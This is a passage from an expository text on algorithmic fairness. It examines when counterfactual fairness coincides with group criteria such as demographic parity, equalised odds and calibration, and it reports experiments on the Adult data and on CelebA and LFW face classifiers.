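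The converse, that parity leads to counterfactual fairness, is the disputed part. As described at the beginning, it relies on declaring a predictor's output to be U. Silva adds that for a predictor with parity, an adversary can choose a causal model that fits the data and makes the predictor unfair. The converse does hold under strong assumptions. Suppose that X = A + ε, where a person's ε is the same whatever the value of A, and that all variables are normally distributed. A linear predictor is then

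λ₁A + λ₂X = (λ₁ + λ₂)A + λ₂ε.

Parity requires λ₁ = −λ₂, which reduces the predictor to λ₂ε, so it is fair. As shown earlier, it would be unfair if ε were drawn separately for each value of A.

A similar special case exists for classifiers when group membership is unconfounded, people would keep their rank on a single continuous feature if their group changed, and the classifier accepts everyone above a cut-off for their group. If both groups have the same acceptance rate, the classifier accepts the same ranks in each, so changing someone's group would not change their label. This argument no longer works with several features or a less regular rule.

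One of Rosenblatt and Witter's results also counts against the equivalence of counterfactual fairness and demographic parity. They compared the knowledge-based predictor with two simple procedures that achieve parity by adjusting predictions within each group. The methods ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men in very different orders. They ask how algorithms that are fair under the same definitions can treat individuals so differently. This is probably because parity limits how many members of a group receive each prediction but not which ones. An auditor with a credible estimate of U can run a stronger test by comparing the groups' acceptance rates among people with equal U. If noise is re-sampled, passing this test is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

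### Which group criterion fits which data

Parity can also be the wrong test when the data cover only a selected part of the population. Suppose half of each group has high ability and a classifier accepts exactly these people, which is counterfactually fair. If the data include everyone in group 0 but leave out half of the low-ability members of group 1, the acceptance rates in the data are 50 per cent for group 0 and 67 per cent for group 1, so the classifier would fail a parity test despite being fair.

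Anthis and Veitch work out which group criterion a fair classifier satisfies in three such situations:

| Source of bias | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Group affects how the outcome is recorded | Police are more likely to record crimes by one group | Demographic parity |
| Group and outcome affect who is in the data | Laboratory data omit people who were never tested | Equalised odds: equal acceptance rates among people with the same Y |
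| Group and features affect who is in the data | A bank has data only on its own customers | Calibration: equal rates of Y = 1 among people with the same prediction |

In their semi-synthetic test, they introduced each kind of bias into the Adult data and measured the group differences for a counterfactually fair classifier:

| Source of bias | Parity difference | Equalised odds difference | Calibration difference |
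|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of the outcome | −0.001 | 0.091 | −0.816 |
| Selection by outcome | 0.132 | −0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection by features | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each case, the classifier practically satisfied the matching criterion and violated the other two, so an auditor who picked the wrong criterion would have judged a fair classifier unfair. On data without the bias, the fair classifier was more accurate than an unconstrained one in the first two cases (82.0 against 80.3 per cent, and 86.6 against 85.7) and equally accurate in the third.

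The experiment supports only one direction of the equivalence, from counterfactual fairness to the group criterion. The other direction needs two assumptions. The first is that, among people in the same group, only the part of the features that A does not affect carries information about Y. This fails if, for example, group membership lowers a test score that helps predict graduation even once the unaffected features are known. The second, faithfulness, is that no causal effects cancel exactly.

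Faithfulness is doubtful for classifiers trained to meet a group criterion, because such training can create this kind of cancellation. The reversed rule in the pass-mark example achieves parity in this way, by accepting those who pass in one group and those who fail in the other. Anthis and Veitch propose using existing group-fairness tools to enforce counterfactual fairness, but a classifier trained with those tools could pass the group test and still treat individuals unfairly.

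### Fair to individuals but not to groups: image classifiers

For photographs, researchers can create a counterfactual record by editing the image. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in two collections of face photographs, CelebA and LFW. Five annotators checked each pair for changes in features such as facial hair and jawline, and in anything else that should have stayed the same. Of the pairs, 230 of 720 from CelebA and 144 of 632 from LFW passed. Five other annotators then judged that the apparent sex had changed correctly in at least 96 per cent of the pairs that passed.

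The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. Jung and colleagues measured flip rates on the edited pairs and the equalised-odds gap, meaning the largest difference between the sexes in how often people with the same true label receive a given prediction, on the original test photographs:

| Training | CelebA: flip rate | CelebA: group gap | LFW: flip rate | LFW: group gap |
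|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 | 18.1% | 7.7 |
| With edited copies added | 4.7% | 44.7 | 12.2% | 7.9 |
| With a penalty on differences within pairs | 2.5% | 51.0 | 9.2% | 8.7 |

The penalty reduced the flip rate by three quarters on CelebA and by half on LFW, but the gap between the sexes grew slightly. This is weak evidence that the penalty makes group fairness worse, since the gap on LFW grew by only one percentage point, but it shows much more clearly that fewer flips did not bring the groups closer together. The exact flip rates are also uncertain, because a rate of 2.5 per cent corresponds to about six of the 230 pairs.

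Jung and colleagues explain the result by attributes such as hair length, which is correlated with visible sex characteristics but, in their causal model, not caused by them. Editing those characteristics in a photograph leaves the hair unchanged, so a classifier can rely on hair length and still make the same prediction for the edited version. But hair length differs between men and women in the original photographs, so the error rates differ too. They prove that the group gap of a counterfactually fair classifier is limited by how strongly its predictions depend on such attributes. They also propose a training method that reduces this dependence, and report that classifiers can then satisfy both criteria.

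The result depends on assuming that sex does not affect hair length. If women wear their hair longer because of social expectations about their sex, the counterfactual photograph of a woman as a man should usually have shorter hair. A classifier that relies on hair length could then change its prediction and would no longer count as counterfactually fair.
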